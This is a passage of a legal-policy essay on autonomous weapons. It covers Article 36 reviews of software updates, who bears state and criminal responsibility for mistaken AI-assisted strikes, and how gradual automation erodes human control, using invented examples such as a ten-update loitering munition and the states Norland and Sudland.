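Reviewers also need to know what counts as part of a weapon system. The Netherlands and Switzerland include a targeting sensor installed in a missile system. Buchan counts the whole of Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, as one weapon system because an unbroken chain runs from identifying a rocket to intercepting it.

In a network, the chain may be different each time. Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) raises this problem in its analysis of the description that the Geneva Group adopted in September. The Group now describes an autonomous weapon system as consisting of weapons and "technological components operating together", whereas earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated". The Chair said that the new wording meant the same, but Sari doubts it. Engineers normally design a launcher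 and its missile for each other, whereas a drone, a data program and a gun can operate together for one afternoon. Which of them finds the target and which confirms it may depend on what is available, so the combination may be impossible to determine in advance.

Suppose a brigade links three drones, two recognition programs and four launchers, so that any drone can feed either program and either program can direct any launcher. There are 3 × 2 × 4 = 24 possible chains. Adding one drone creates eight more, even if that drone carries only a camera.

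The Group's description also depends on what a system can do. Sari points out that equipment which is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare might therefore need a review because it could feed an autonomous weapon. He adds that it is unclear whether states intended this. A reviewer could review the rules for forming chains instead of testing every chain. For instance, the reviewer might approve the brigade's network only if no program can send coordinates to a launcher without an operator's confirmation. The brigade could then add drones without a full review each time, if they were of a type already tested.

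### The Geneva clause on modifications

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the Geneva Group's draft of December 2025, contained two clauses on legal review. One repeated much of Article 36 for lethal autonomous weapon systems. The other provided that states should review further development of existing systems, and "modifications" to them, if these had a "significant impact" on how the systems identify, select and engage targets or on the effects users expect.

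The reference to effects is useful because it could cover a retrained program that has the same functions but makes different mistakes. However, the draft did not define "significant" or specify whether a reviewer should compare the modified system with the previous version or with the version lawyers last reviewed. The plural "modifications" allows a reviewer to consider several changes together but does not require it.

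In the final week of talks, the United Kingdom proposed "material impact" because legal reviewers know that standard better. According to a United Nations transcript, the Chair told the Group on 3 September that the revised draft used "material" throughout because terms such as "substantially" were ambiguous. This change brought the draft closer to Buchan's test, but a reviewer would still have to decide which earlier version of the system to compare with the current one.

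The United States then said it could not accept the clause, according to another United Nations transcript from the same day. Russia wanted to delete a sub-paragraph, apparently the same one, as redundant. The United Kingdom objected that the clause required a review of the modification itself rather than its effect on the system's ability to comply with the law. Brazil recalled an earlier American proposal and suggested referring to substantial changes in the circumstances in which a force could lawfully use the weapon. The Chair set the paragraph aside for more work.

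The Group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The United Nations recorded that, shortly before the adoption, Türkiye said each country would conduct the legal reviews in paragraph 37 according to its own obligations. A provision on legal reviews was therefore still in the text then. Türkiye did not mention modifications, so its statement does not establish whether the separate clause remained or how it was worded.

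### Ten updates that remove the operator's choice

A fictional force has a loitering munition that sends live video to an operator. She searches the video and marks one vehicle, and the munition dives on it. Over several months, the manufacturer releases ten updates.

**Invented example: ten updates to a loitering munition**

| Update | What changes | What the operator still chooses |
|---|---|---|
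| 1 | The software draws a box around each vehicle. | The vehicle |
| 2 | It colours the boxes by how closely they match a rocket launcher. | The vehicle |
| 3 | It hides the boxes with the poorest matches. | The vehicle, mostly from those still boxed |
| 4 | Engineers retrain it to find camouflaged launchers. | The vehicle, mostly from those still boxed |
| 5 | It places the cursor on the best match. | Whether to accept the suggested vehicle |
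| 6 | She can confirm three vehicles together, and the munition takes the easiest to reach. | Three acceptable vehicles |
| 7 | The limit rises from three to ten. | Ten acceptable vehicles |
| 8 | One key confirms every match in an area she marks. | The area, and any vehicle she decides to exclude |
| 9 | Her confirmation lasts ten minutes, in case the vehicles move. | The area, and any vehicle she decides to exclude |
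| 10 | It also covers matching vehicles that enter the area in those ten minutes. | The area and the starting time |

An officer who compares each update only with the version before it can judge all ten insignificant. Updates 1, 2, 3 and 5 change only what the operator sees. Update 7 raises a number, and update 9 adds a timer. Updates 6, 8 and 10 are harder to call insignificant, and a strict reviewer might stop any of them. But by update 10 the munition already selects from the vehicles in an area, so letting it also select from a few that arrive late may seem a minor convenience.

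Lawyers could disagree about when the munition became an autonomous weapon. On 4 September the Chair distinguished a group of targets that the attackers have determined, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. At update 6, the three vehicles that the operator confirms are a group that the attackers have determined. At update 10, vehicles that arrive after she presses the key belong only to a class. Update 8 is less clear, because the vehicles are already there when she presses the key but she may not have looked at them.

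The December draft handles this sequence badly. Its clause on modifications covers only *existing* autonomous weapons, and the force does not have one for most of the sequence. The main review clause would apply when the force adopts one, but an officer who has recorded update 10 as a small correction to version 9 is unlikely to ask for a full review. Article 36 is broader because the munition was a weapon from the start, so a material change at any point would make it a new weapon that requires review.

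The British policy would require a further review for most or all of the updates. Even so, ten reviews could all end in approval if each reviewer accepted the previous version and examined only the latest change.

### Counting changes together, fixed intervals and whole workflows

A force could instead compare every update with the last version that passed a full review. At update 6, the reviewer would compare an operator who searches the video for one vehicle with an operator who confirms three suggestions and leaves the choice to the munition. Most reviewers would probably call that change material. The ICRC's guide supports this comparison, because it refers to a weapon modified since it passed a review. The force would have to keep the old version, or good records of it, and record what people did at the time as well as what the software did.

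After a full review, the new version becomes the basis for comparing later changes. This need not allow small changes to add up unexamined, because a full review considers whether the force can lawfully use the system as it now stands, however small the latest change was.

Reviews at fixed intervals are simpler to administer but can come too late. If the manufacturer releases an update every two weeks, all ten updates take 20 weeks, and an annual review might come more than seven months after the tenth. A review after every third update would examine versions 3, 6 and 9, but leave version 10 in service without review until update 12. Regular reviews are more useful for changes that happen without an update, such as learning in the field or an order to use the munition somewhere new. Australia's plan to review autonomous weapons in service could cover these changes, even if Buchan is right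 that Article 36 does not require continuous review.

Neither approach helps much if reviewers examine only the software. Suppose 10 of every 100 suggested vehicles are wrong and the operator catches eight of them, so two wrong suggestions lead to strikes. Retraining then cuts the wrong suggestions to five, but the operator now confirms vehicles in groups and catches only one of the five, so four lead to strikes. The force now attacks twice as many wrong vehicles for every 100 suggestions, even though the software makes half as many errors.

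To notice this, a reviewer has to treat the whole workflow as a method of warfare, including the number of staff, the time they have and the way they approve targets. Such a review could also cover a commander's decision to approve targets in lists of forty, which needs no new software. However, the legal basis for this kind of review is weaker. If methods exclude tactics and procedures, as Buchan thinks, a force could describe approval in lists as a procedure. In any case, the United States does not generally review methods. A state may still choose to review more than the law requires, but its reviewers would need records of what staff do, since the manual may say that an operator studies every vehicle even if this does not happen in practice.

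Written conditions may be the easiest remedy. If the original approval states only that the munition is lawful, later officers have little to compare an update with. If it states that an operator must pick out each vehicle on live video, update 6 breaks that condition, and nobody has to decide whether the change is "significant" or "material". Article 36 provides a firm basis for such conditions because it covers weapons whose use would be unlawful in only some circumstances, and Australia's guide allows reviewers to attach them. Participants at a 2023 expert meeting cited by Buchan said that users of autonomous weapons and their legal advisers need to know these conditions so they can tell when to seek a further review and when ordinary legal advice is enough. The force could still drop a condition that became inconvenient, and outsiders would probably not find out because most reviews are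 secret.

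## Who is responsible when a decision is divided

If the munition in the last example kills a family in their car after its tenth update, the engineers, the legal reviewer, the operator and the commander have all contributed to the deaths. International law provides for the responsibility of the state, of individuals who commit war crimes, and of commanders for crimes by their subordinates. More than one of these can apply to the same deaths, since state and individual responsibility operate side by side, as Boutin notes in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*.

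### What each kind of responsibility requires

A state is responsible for every breach of IHL by its armed forces, whether or not anyone committed a crime. SIPRI (2022) calls state responsibility the baseline for violations. Nobody has to prove that a particular person meant harm. If staff could feasibly have verified a target and did not, the state has broken Article 57 and must make reparation.

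Lawyers disagree about whether a state breaks the ban on attacking civilians when its forces attack them because of an honest and reasonable mistake. The legal scholar Abhimanyu Jain argues that it does not. Gaeta and Bo, in the *Introduction* to the journal issue that contains Jain's article, lean towards the view that it does, because the ban has no exception for mistakes and the general rules on state responsibility do not list error as an excuse. The disagreement matters less when the mistake was unreasonable, since the state will then normally have failed to take a feasible precaution.

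A war crime requires a serious violation and a guilty mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), normally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause the result or known that it would happen "in the ordinary course of events".

The required mental element is lower for commanders. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable if she knew or should have known that forces under her control were committing crimes or about to do so, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. But someone under her control must have committed a crime. Software cannot commit one, so if her staff honestly relied on its mistaken output, there may be no crime for which she is liable as their superior. She may still be guilty of a crime of her own, for instance because of what she ordered.

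### Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime

An officer is reckless if he realises there is a serious and unjustified risk that his target is civilian, and attacks anyway. He is negligent if he should have realised this but did not. Few people who rely on targeting software want to kill civilians, so the chance of convicting any of them depends heavily on whether recklessness is enough.

Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, argue that outside the ICC, recklessness is enough to make someone criminally responsible for attacking civilians. Article 85 of Additional Protocol I makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully", and the ICRC, in its commentary, interprets that word to include recklessness. The Yugoslavia tribunal adopted this interpretation but excluded mere negligence in its Galić trial judgment, and it did the same in later cases.

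In *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (2021), Cox, a former US Army legal adviser, accepts recklessness only in limited conditions and calls the Galić line of cases "irreparably flawed". Cox points out that the evidence is partly circular, because the tribunal relied on the ICRC's commentary and the ICRC's later study of customary law relied on the tribunal. The study also supported its general statement about recklessness with only one judgment, from a case about detainees in a prison camp.

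The criminal lawyer Jens Ohlin has a different worry about treating recklessness as a form of intent. A commander who attacks an arms depot may know that civilians nearby will die, and the proportionality rule sometimes permits this. Ohlin argues that lawful attacks would become crimes if knowingly risking civilian deaths counted as intentionally attacking civilians. He would prefer states to create a separate crime of recklessly attacking civilians. Hathaway and Khan reply that collateral damage is a separate issue. Ohlin's objection seems weaker if the crime covers only recklessness about whether the *target* is civilian, because the depot is a lawful target.

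The Rome Statute's drafters considered including recklessness but left it out, so an honest mistake about the target is a defence at the ICC even if it was unreasonable. Hathaway and Khan answer that the ICC is a court of last resort for the gravest crimes, and that its statute expressly leaves other international law unaffected. They are right that the statute does not settle customary law, but Cox's criticism shows that the case for a general recklessness standard is less secure than its frequent repetition suggests.

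Similar cases can lead to very different legal results. In 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges, because it found that none of them knew the building was a hospital. In 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men of murder for their part in shooting down Flight MH17, a Malaysian airliner, over Ukraine, although the missile crew had probably mistaken it for a military aircraft. The court applied ordinary criminal law, under which it was enough that they intended to kill the people aboard. Soldiers of a state can usually claim immunity from such charges for lawful acts of war.

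### An invented strike on a family car

A force uses software to find cars that carry rockets for an armed group. A family of five is leaving a village with rolled carpets tied to the roof of their car. The software scores the car 94 out of 100, an officer approves the strike, and a missile kills all five. The target was not urgent, and a second drone was free to follow the car for twenty minutes, during which the children would have got out at a well.

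The state is responsible because its forces skipped a feasible check. It does not matter which of them was most at fault.

**Invented example: five contributors to one unlawful strike**

| Contributor | What they knew | What they did | Possible criminal charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data team | They had few videos of civilian cars with loaded roofs. | Labelled the training data and recorded the shortage as a minor problem | Probably none |
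| Software supplier | In tests, the program mistook one loaded family car in eight for a rocket carrier. | Sold the program and put the figure in an appendix | Aiding a war crime, but only if somebody committed one and the supplier had the required knowledge or purpose |
| Analyst | There were long rolls on the roof. | Assumed that the program had allowed for them and sent the file on | Probably no war crime; perhaps a military offence of neglecting her duty |
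| Approving officer | The score was 94 and a second drone was free. | Assumed that the analyst had checked the video and approved the strike | A war crime only if he realised that the car might well be civilian, and only where recklessness is enough |
| Commander | The unit had already hit two family cars by mistake. | Told staff to keep up the pace | The most likely of the five to face a war crimes charge, where recklessness is enough |

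The data team and the supplier are hard to hold criminally responsible because they worked long before the strike. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, notes that programmers usually work in peacetime, without the link to a particular conflict that a war crime requires. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person who aids a crime must also act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. According to Gaeta, Marta Bo, a researcher in international criminal law, is more willing to hold programmers responsible because they retain some control through the design and may be able to foresee crimes. Gaeta also raises the possibility that people who carry out Article 36 reviews could be criminally liable for serious failures, but leaves the idea for others to explore.

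The approving officer could have been guilty if the analyst had written, "This may be a family moving house." If he had read that note and approved the strike without using the second drone, he would have known of the risk and taken it. That would probably be reckless, although the ICC would require more than recklessness. Without the note, he has a much better defence, even though he made much the same decision.

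The commander's position depends on how many strikes the unit had carried out, including the two mistakes. If it had attacked five cars, 40 percent of those strikes were wrong, and she could hardly claim that another mistake was unlikely. If it had attacked 400, the rate was half of one percent. In the Blaškić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals chamber held that a person who gives an order must be aware of a "substantial likelihood" that a crime will follow. Only the first of these rates looks substantial. Her lawyers would add that the officer who carried out her order honestly thought the car was carrying rockets, so no crime followed from it. A prosecutor would then have to show that she committed the crime herself by acting through innocent people.

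### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the term "responsibility gap" to autonomous weapons in 2007, according to *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*. Andreas Matthias had introduced it three years earlier for machines that learn. Such machines can make mistakes that neither their makers nor their users could foresee, so it seems unfair to blame either. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, extends the problem to people who rely on an algorithm's advice. The officer in the example relied on such advice and killed five civilians, but nobody had the guilty mind that the crime requires.

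Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, replies that this gap is not new, because a soldier who sincerely mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no war crime either. He thinks the gap should worry us only if machines make it larger, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, accepts that the gap already exists but objects to treating it as inevitable. She also doubts that anyone can separate human errors from machine errors, because most military AI works with people. In the example, the officer's mistake and the program's mistake are parts of the same event. Bo's objection is convincing, but it does not show that the gap is growing.

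Another reply is that somebody always decided to use the system. Gaeta argues that an attack by an autonomous weapon is the user's act, even if the weapon hits something the user did not intend, and that the state is responsible for it. She warns that otherwise it could become impossible to establish that states had broken the rules on attacks. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody acted, but it does not show that the user had a guilty mind, so a gap remains in criminal responsibility but not in state responsibility.

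State responsibility has weaknesses of its own. A state may call the strike an unforeseeable accident, and Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac report concern that complex and opaque systems will make this claim easier. It could also plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control, but this plea fails if the state helped cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. Governments often compensate families without admitting they broke the law. Some lawyers therefore want strict liability, under which a state would pay for the harm even if nobody was at fault.

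Blame can also fall on the wrong person. Bo cites research on aviation accidents in which automated systems had taken over more of the flying, but investigators and courts still focused on the pilot. In the family car example, the approving officer is the easiest to blame because his name is on the approval, but he had never seen the appendix or the reports of the two earlier mistakes.

### What gradual change adds

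Before the force adopted the software, one analyst might have followed the car, seen the children and advised the commander. If she had ignored what she saw, a prosecutor would have had a suspect who knew the important facts. After several small changes, the supplier knows the error rate, the analyst has seen the carpets, the officer knows about the spare drone, and the commander knows about the earlier strikes. A criminal court cannot treat their combined knowledge as one person's. State responsibility suits such cases better because, as SIPRI points out, it is collective and takes account of duties that many people carry out at different stages.

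When an automated strike goes ahead unless an operator vetoes it, his mistake is a failure to act. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) describes a weapon that is programmed to attack a tank but heads for a bus full of civilians, and raises the question of whether it matters if the operator missed the danger or saw it and let the attack continue. The difference may decide whether he was negligent or reckless. Even if he saw the danger, he may be harder to convict than an officer who ordered the strike, because the Rome Statute has no general rule that makes people liable for failing to act.

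A lower mental standard, such as recklessness, would not solve all of this. According to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, an earlier article by Bo found that people working with machines would often not be reckless either, because the machine affects which risks they notice. After hundreds of good recommendations from a machine, an officer may see no risk in the next one.

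Records of past errors can have the opposite effect, because it is harder to call a mistake unforeseeable after it has happened several times. During NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, a pilot aimed at a railway bridge and hit a train he had not known was coming. He then fired a second bomb, which also hit the train. Ten people died. The committee that later reviewed the bombing disagreed about whether the second bomb was reckless, but agreed not to recommend an investigation.

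Hathaway and Khan apply similar reasoning to whole armed forces. Drawing on more than 1,300 American assessments of reported civilian casualties, they found recurring kinds of error, including misidentified targets and undetected civilians. They argue that a pattern of predictable and preventable mistakes can be reckless even if no single strike was. But they add that such failures persist because no one person is clearly responsible for correcting them. They expect more from the state's duty to fix a faulty system than from additional prosecutions.

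Approving many targets may strengthen the case against an individual. Suppose a commander approves 40 names from the invented list described earlier, knowing that about 17 percent of the men on it are civilians. The chance that all 40 are fighters is less than one in a thousand, so she can be almost certain that she is approving attacks on some civilians. A prosecutor could argue that this meets even the Rome Statute's test, because she knows that civilians will be attacked in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that she wanted to attack only fighters, and could cite a 2008 ICC decision that, according to Bo, requires direct intent for crimes of this kind. No court has settled the point. As of May 2025, Bo knew of no prosecution over an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting system.

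The view that dividing the work protects individuals has better support so far than the view that error records will convict them. The first view matches how criminal law treats knowledge, and in Kunduz nobody was charged after a combination of human errors and equipment failures. The argument from records is stronger against the state and against senior officers who received the reports and changed nothing. For example, the officials who reportedly bypassed alerts before the Minab strike could hardly claim that they had not been warned.

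Records are useful only if someone keeps them and they reach a person who can act on them. Khan checked 130 American casualty records in an index and found that 68 were incomplete. If guilt depends on what officers actually knew, a force can also benefit from not investigating, because officers who never learn about mistakes are harder to convict. SIPRI recommends that states explain who has which role in using autonomous weapons and how they investigate harmful incidents. A force could go further and require one officer to collect the software's known errors and decide whether to keep using it. It would be fair to hold that officer responsible only if she had the authority to suspend the software.

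## Whether gradual change is a separate legal problem

An officer with the authority to suspend a program will do so only if she notices that something has gone wrong, and ten years of small changes are harder to notice than one large change. This does not show that the law treats gradual and sudden change differently.

Norland and Sudland are imaginary states with identical armies. At first, each strike unit has twelve analysts who study drone video by hand. One Monday, Norland buys a targeting system that finds targets, estimates civilian harm and fires unless an operator vetoes the strike within a minute. Norland also moves eight analysts in each unit to other work, leaving four. By that Monday, Sudland has the same software, staffing and veto period, but it made the change over ten years, through forty updates, orders and staff cuts. The next day, each army's system mistakes a farm truck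 for a rocket launcher. Neither operator vetoes the strike, and each army kills a family of four.

### Why the route may make no difference

The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to both attacks, and none of them depends on how the attacker acquired its equipment. If four analysts could feasibly have checked the truck, both states broke Article 57. A court would have no rule on attacks to cite if it excused or condemned Sudland for changing slowly.

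*Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014) goes further, arguing that lawyers should be neutral between people and machines and ask only how well each complies with the law. Anderson and Waxman are American law professors, and Reisner used to head the Israeli army's international law department. The ICRC also calls the rules "technology neutral", yet it concludes that people must judge whether attacks are lawful. Neutrality about technology therefore does not settle how much human control the law requires, but it does support the narrower point about Norland and Sudland, which use the same technology in the same way.

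### Learning by small steps

Anderson and colleagues expected automation to advance "one small automated step at a time", with the automation of one function creating a need to automate the next. For example, if an aircraft flies too fast for a pilot to control, its weapons may have to be automatic to keep up with its other systems.

Anderson and colleagues think the law should adapt gradually too, because governments that negotiate a treaty too early tend to commit themselves to rigid positions before anyone knows what the technology can do. They want states to publish national policies, share what they learn, and have lawyers and engineers turn legal duties into testable requirements. An international instrument would come later and consist largely of standards that states had already converged on. It might, for example, require every autonomous weapon to have a human override.

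Sudland shows the appeal of this approach. It can compare its strikes before and after each of its forty changes, and reverse any change that causes more mistakes. Norland changes everything at once, so if its mistakes double, it will struggle to tell whether the cause is the software, the loss of analysts or the one-minute limit.

But Sudland learns only if somebody measures the results. The Pentagon considered it impractical to isolate its damage-estimation tool's effect on actual harm, and most states keep their weapon reviews secret. In the University of Amsterdam interview *AI's mistakes in warfare* (2026), Klaudia Klonowska, the legal scholar who treats decision support as a method of warfare, said that engineers work alongside commanders, constantly update the interface, data and models, and usually cannot test the updated systems adequately. A force that has used a system for ten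 years may therefore have very little experience with the current version.

Gradual legal change also has to keep pace with the technology. In 2014 Anderson and colleagues saw a "probably short-lived" opportunity to settle the rules before armed forces fielded autonomous weapons in large numbers. Maven was in use in combat three years later, and in September 2026 states were still arguing about which modifications to a weapon require a review.

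### Changes too small to attract attention

The argument that gradual change is a separate legal problem has four premises: small changes escape scrutiny, commanders judge one another by current practice, repeated practice alters what states accept, and lost skills make the change hard to undo. One way to test each premise is to imagine Norland ten years after its purchase. If Norland has the same problem by then, the passage of time caused it, not the small steps.

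Norland's purchase needs a contract, a budget and, if Norland is a party to Additional Protocol I, a legal review. Members of parliament can ask about it and journalists can write about it. Sudland may never carry out a full review if each of its changes falls below the threshold for one.

Klonowska warns that any small change to code can have big consequences. Suppose thirty of Sudland's forty changes are software updates, and each has a 2 percent chance of introducing a serious fault that a quick check would miss. The chance of at least one such fault is about 45 percent (1 − 0.98³⁰). Norland has bought the same code, including any faults, but its testers can examine the complete system before anybody depends on it.

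A large purchase does not guarantee careful scrutiny. A parliament may approve it in an afternoon, and reviewers who see a complicated system all at once may understand it less well than engineers who have worked on it for years. Sudland could also largely avoid the problem by comparing each update with the last fully reviewed version, although states do not agree that the law requires this. However long Norland uses its system, it will have had one occasion on which people could consider the whole change, so the passage of time does not explain this difference between the two states.

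### What other commanders do

Much of the evidence of what a reasonable commander would have done is likely to come from other officers. On Tuesday, officers in Norland would say that until last week they always watched the previous day's video before a strike. In Sudland, if a tenth of the officers leave each year, about 35 percent of those who served under the old system are still there after ten years (0.9¹⁰). The officers who replaced the rest could truthfully say that they have never seen anyone watch the video.

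Common practice is only evidence of what is reasonable. If a court treated it as the test, Sudland's commander would have the better defence, although the two commanders did the same thing. Courts in other fields have found whole professions careless. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios. A court could likewise find that Sudland's officers should have kept watching the video, especially if the army's own records showed that officers used to spot families on it.

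New technology can also raise the standard. If most commanders have software that detects people behind walls, a commander who leaves it off will find it harder to defend an attack as reasonable. The standard can therefore drift in either direction, and courts have not had the chance to show which direction they would accept because there have been no prosecutions over AI-enabled targeting.

Norland will have the same shortage of experienced witnesses in ten years, so this drift results mainly from the passage of time. Small steps make the drift harder to resist, because Sudland's officers never see a sharp contrast between old and new methods that might lead one of them to object.

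### Practice as a source of norms

Governments can also change their expectations. *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (Bode and Huelss, 2018) criticises theories that look for new norms mainly in open debate and neglect what armed forces do. Bode and Huelss use "norm" broadly. CORDIS's *Transforming Norms Research through Practices*, a report on Bode's research project, defines norms as social or legal understandings of what is appropriate. Such a norm can be influential even if not everyone shares it. In the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode gives the example of slavery, which people once treated as normal.

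Bode and Huelss argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Norms* that decades of using systems with autonomous features have already set standards for what counts as meaningful human control. Their main example is air defence. This could happen if a navy installs a gun that leaves its operator a few seconds to intervene, other navies buy similar guns, and diplomats cite them as an example of acceptable autonomy. A few seconds of supervision may then seem enough elsewhere, although these guns are acceptable largely because they fire at missiles in a small area around a ship.

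This account is plausible, but cause and effect are hard to separate. Navies may have accepted such short supervision because missiles are fast, without changing their view of other weapons. Governments' statements have also moved toward human control, which seventy states stressed in 2022. Military practice and government statements about what it should be seem to have diverged, and it is not clear which will prevail. In *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, Bode, Huelss and colleagues compare Chinese, Russian and American practice and argue that it will keep shaping these norms unless states agree on global rules.

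A change in expectations is not yet a change in law. Practice can affect the law in two main ways:

- **Subsequent practice.** Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the way the parties apply a treaty counts towards its interpretation if it establishes their agreement on what the treaty means. The United States and Israel are outside Additional Protocol I, so their use of targeting software cannot establish such an agreement by itself.
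- **Custom.** Custom depends on what states accept as law as well as on what they do, and an army that shortens its checks because it is busy is not expressing a legal opinion.

Both routes are difficult for a practice that other states cannot see. Their silence can count as acceptance only if they knew of the practice and had reason to respond. Norland's purchase gives them an occasion to protest, while Sudland's changes do not, but Sudland's secrecy also weakens any claim that other states have accepted its methods. The International Court of Justice added another obstacle in its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, where it said that conduct inconsistent with a rule should generally be treated as a breach of that rule, not as a sign of a new one.

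Still, Sudland's practice could affect how existing rules are applied without creating or changing any. What is "feasible" or "reasonable" depends partly on what armed forces can do and usually do. If several armies come to treat a one-minute check as normal, a lawyer can argue that it is enough under the existing rules.

In an older case, practice weakened a rule that remained in force. Bode and Huelss (2017) cite the unrestricted submarine warfare of the Second World War, which undermined agreed norms of conduct. The Nuremberg tribunal later found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the law of submarine warfare, but it did not base his sentence on those breaches, in part because the British and American navies had also sunk ships without warning. That practice developed openly and within a few years, so practice does not have to be gradual to weaken a rule.

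### Skills that disappear

The ICRC warns that, without a timely treaty, patterns in the development and use of autonomous weapons "may become difficult to reverse". Staffing is one reason. Norland's analysts started new jobs on Monday, so on Tuesday it can call them back and they will still remember how to read the video. Some of Sudland's analysts left nine years ago, so it would have to recruit new ones, find someone to teach them and accept fewer strikes in the meantime, perhaps during a war.

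In ten years, Norland's former analysts will also have retired or forgotten their skills, so this problem again results mainly from the passage of time. In both states, a force that chose to be short of staff has a weak legal excuse for skipping a check while it can still reverse the shortage. After ten years it may be unable to do so quickly, and its excuse then becomes stronger because it waited.

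Drift among commanders and the loss of skills would therefore eventually trouble Norland too. The other two premises depend more on small steps, because they concern what reviewers, parliaments and foreign governments have a chance to notice. Gradual automation causes a separate problem for rules that take effect only when somebody recognises an event, such as the adoption of a new weapon, but it does not create a new kind of unlawful attack. It can also divide knowledge among so many people that prosecutors find nobody to charge.

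### Legal judgement in numbers

Automation may also change how people understand the law's wording. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, a paper from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, notes that the rules on attacks use words such as "doubt", "feasible" and "excessive", which leave commanders considerable freedom. Software needs exact values. An army might therefore decide that 80 percent certainty removes doubt about a target, or that a precaution with serious military drawbacks is not feasible if it has less than a 20 percent chance of preventing harm.

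Vestner thinks fixed levels of statistical certainty will probably replace the reasonable commander standard for tasks that armies delegate to AI. Armies would then find it simpler to use the same levels for decisions made without AI, and allies would share them. The treaty's meaning would become more numerical without any change to its wording.

Vestner offers the two figures only as examples, but they show how fixed thresholds can lead to bad decisions. Each man on the hypothetical list of suspected fighters described earlier had an 83 percent chance of being a fighter. An 80 percent rule based on that figure would allow attacks on all 5,450 men, including the 950 civilians. The 20 percent rule doesn't account for how many people a precaution might save. A warning with a 10 percent chance of saving 100 people would save ten on average but fall below the threshold, while a warning with a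 30 percent chance of saving one person would pass.

There is good evidence that armed forces want to express these judgements in numbers. Dorsey describes AI as the next step in a longer trend that includes the American limits on civilian casualties. Klonowska's doctoral thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), draws on interviews with military practitioners and examines attempts to encode the legal notion of reasonableness in software. It also describes the integration of AI as slow and experimental, so these attempts do not amount to a finished change in the law. The Pentagon also moved against the trend when it dropped its casualty limits in 2018.

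Vestner's other suggestion, that AI could make the law clearer because states would have to specify exactly how they apply it, is less convincing. Machine-learning programs learn from examples rather than explicit rules, and the engineers who set a threshold may choose one that produces a manageable number of targets, without asking what "doubt" means. Vestner accepts that states may avoid agreeing on common numbers to keep their freedom. A threshold that an army keeps secret cannot become a shared standard, and it would not bind a court that thought it too low.

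Written numbers could, however, make gradual change easier to detect. If Sudland lowered its required certainty from 95 to 80 percent over ten years, the change would be visible in its orders. An army that relies only on judgement would have no comparable record if its commanders gradually came to accept weaker evidence.

### The missing boundary

Nobody can say which of Sudland's forty changes ended human control. Any change someone might pick, such as the twenty-third, left the system looking almost the same as before. Anderson and colleagues make a similar objection to a ban on autonomous weapons. They argue that engineers who can build a weapon with a human override can probably reprogram it to work without one. How much the override matters in practice depends on staffing, training and battle conditions, so an outside observer could hardly tell the two weapons apart. They conclude that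 a ban would be easy to evade and very difficult to enforce.

Philosophers know the first part of this problem as the paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, yet after enough grains there is no heap. Heaps still exist, even though no single grain is decisive. Similarly, Sudland clearly had more control when analysts studied each truck than when an operator had a minute to object.

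Lawmakers often draw exact lines across gradual scales. A car at 51 kilometres an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 50, but a speed limit still has to be a number. The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some weapons from its ban if, among other conditions, they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions. The danger does not change suddenly between nine and ten, but manufacturers and inspectors can count submunitions.

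Lawmakers can also leave a boundary vague and rely on judgement. Anderson and colleagues accept that the proportionality rule binds every attacker, although they say it has no formula and gives clear answers only in gross cases. So they cannot consistently reject a rule on human control just because its boundary is vague.

Several of the limits the ICRC wants for autonomous weapons, such as a maximum running time, are exact, so people can apply them without deciding when human control ends. However, the ICRC's paper does not cover decision-support systems, where the question is how much attention people give to each target.

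A state could limit the number of targets each reviewer approves in a day. With a limit of 20 in an eight-hour shift, a reviewer could spend an average of 24 minutes on each target. She might still use that time poorly, and her commander might ask for a limit of 25 next year. But approving a twenty-first target would break the existing rule, even if that target made little difference by itself. Somebody would have to approve a higher limit, whereas without a fixed limit the number could rise without anyone noticing.

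Rules on human control would still be hard to enforce. Inspectors can count a weapon's submunitions, but they cannot tell by looking at it whether its software waits for an operator. Enforcement would depend heavily on records kept by the state that uses the weapon, and on officials willing to check them.

### Blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines

States have twice agreed to ban weapons in cases that partly resemble this one. In 1995 they adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had fielded them. In 1997 most states agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines, which armies had used for decades. These mines count as autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition.

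**What helped states ban two weapons, compared with gradual automation**

| Condition | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel mines | Gradual automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a ban describe one kind of device? | Yes, by its designed purpose | Yes, by what sets it off | No, the change may involve software, orders and staffing |
| Did armies already depend on it? | No | Many did | Yes, in several armed forces |
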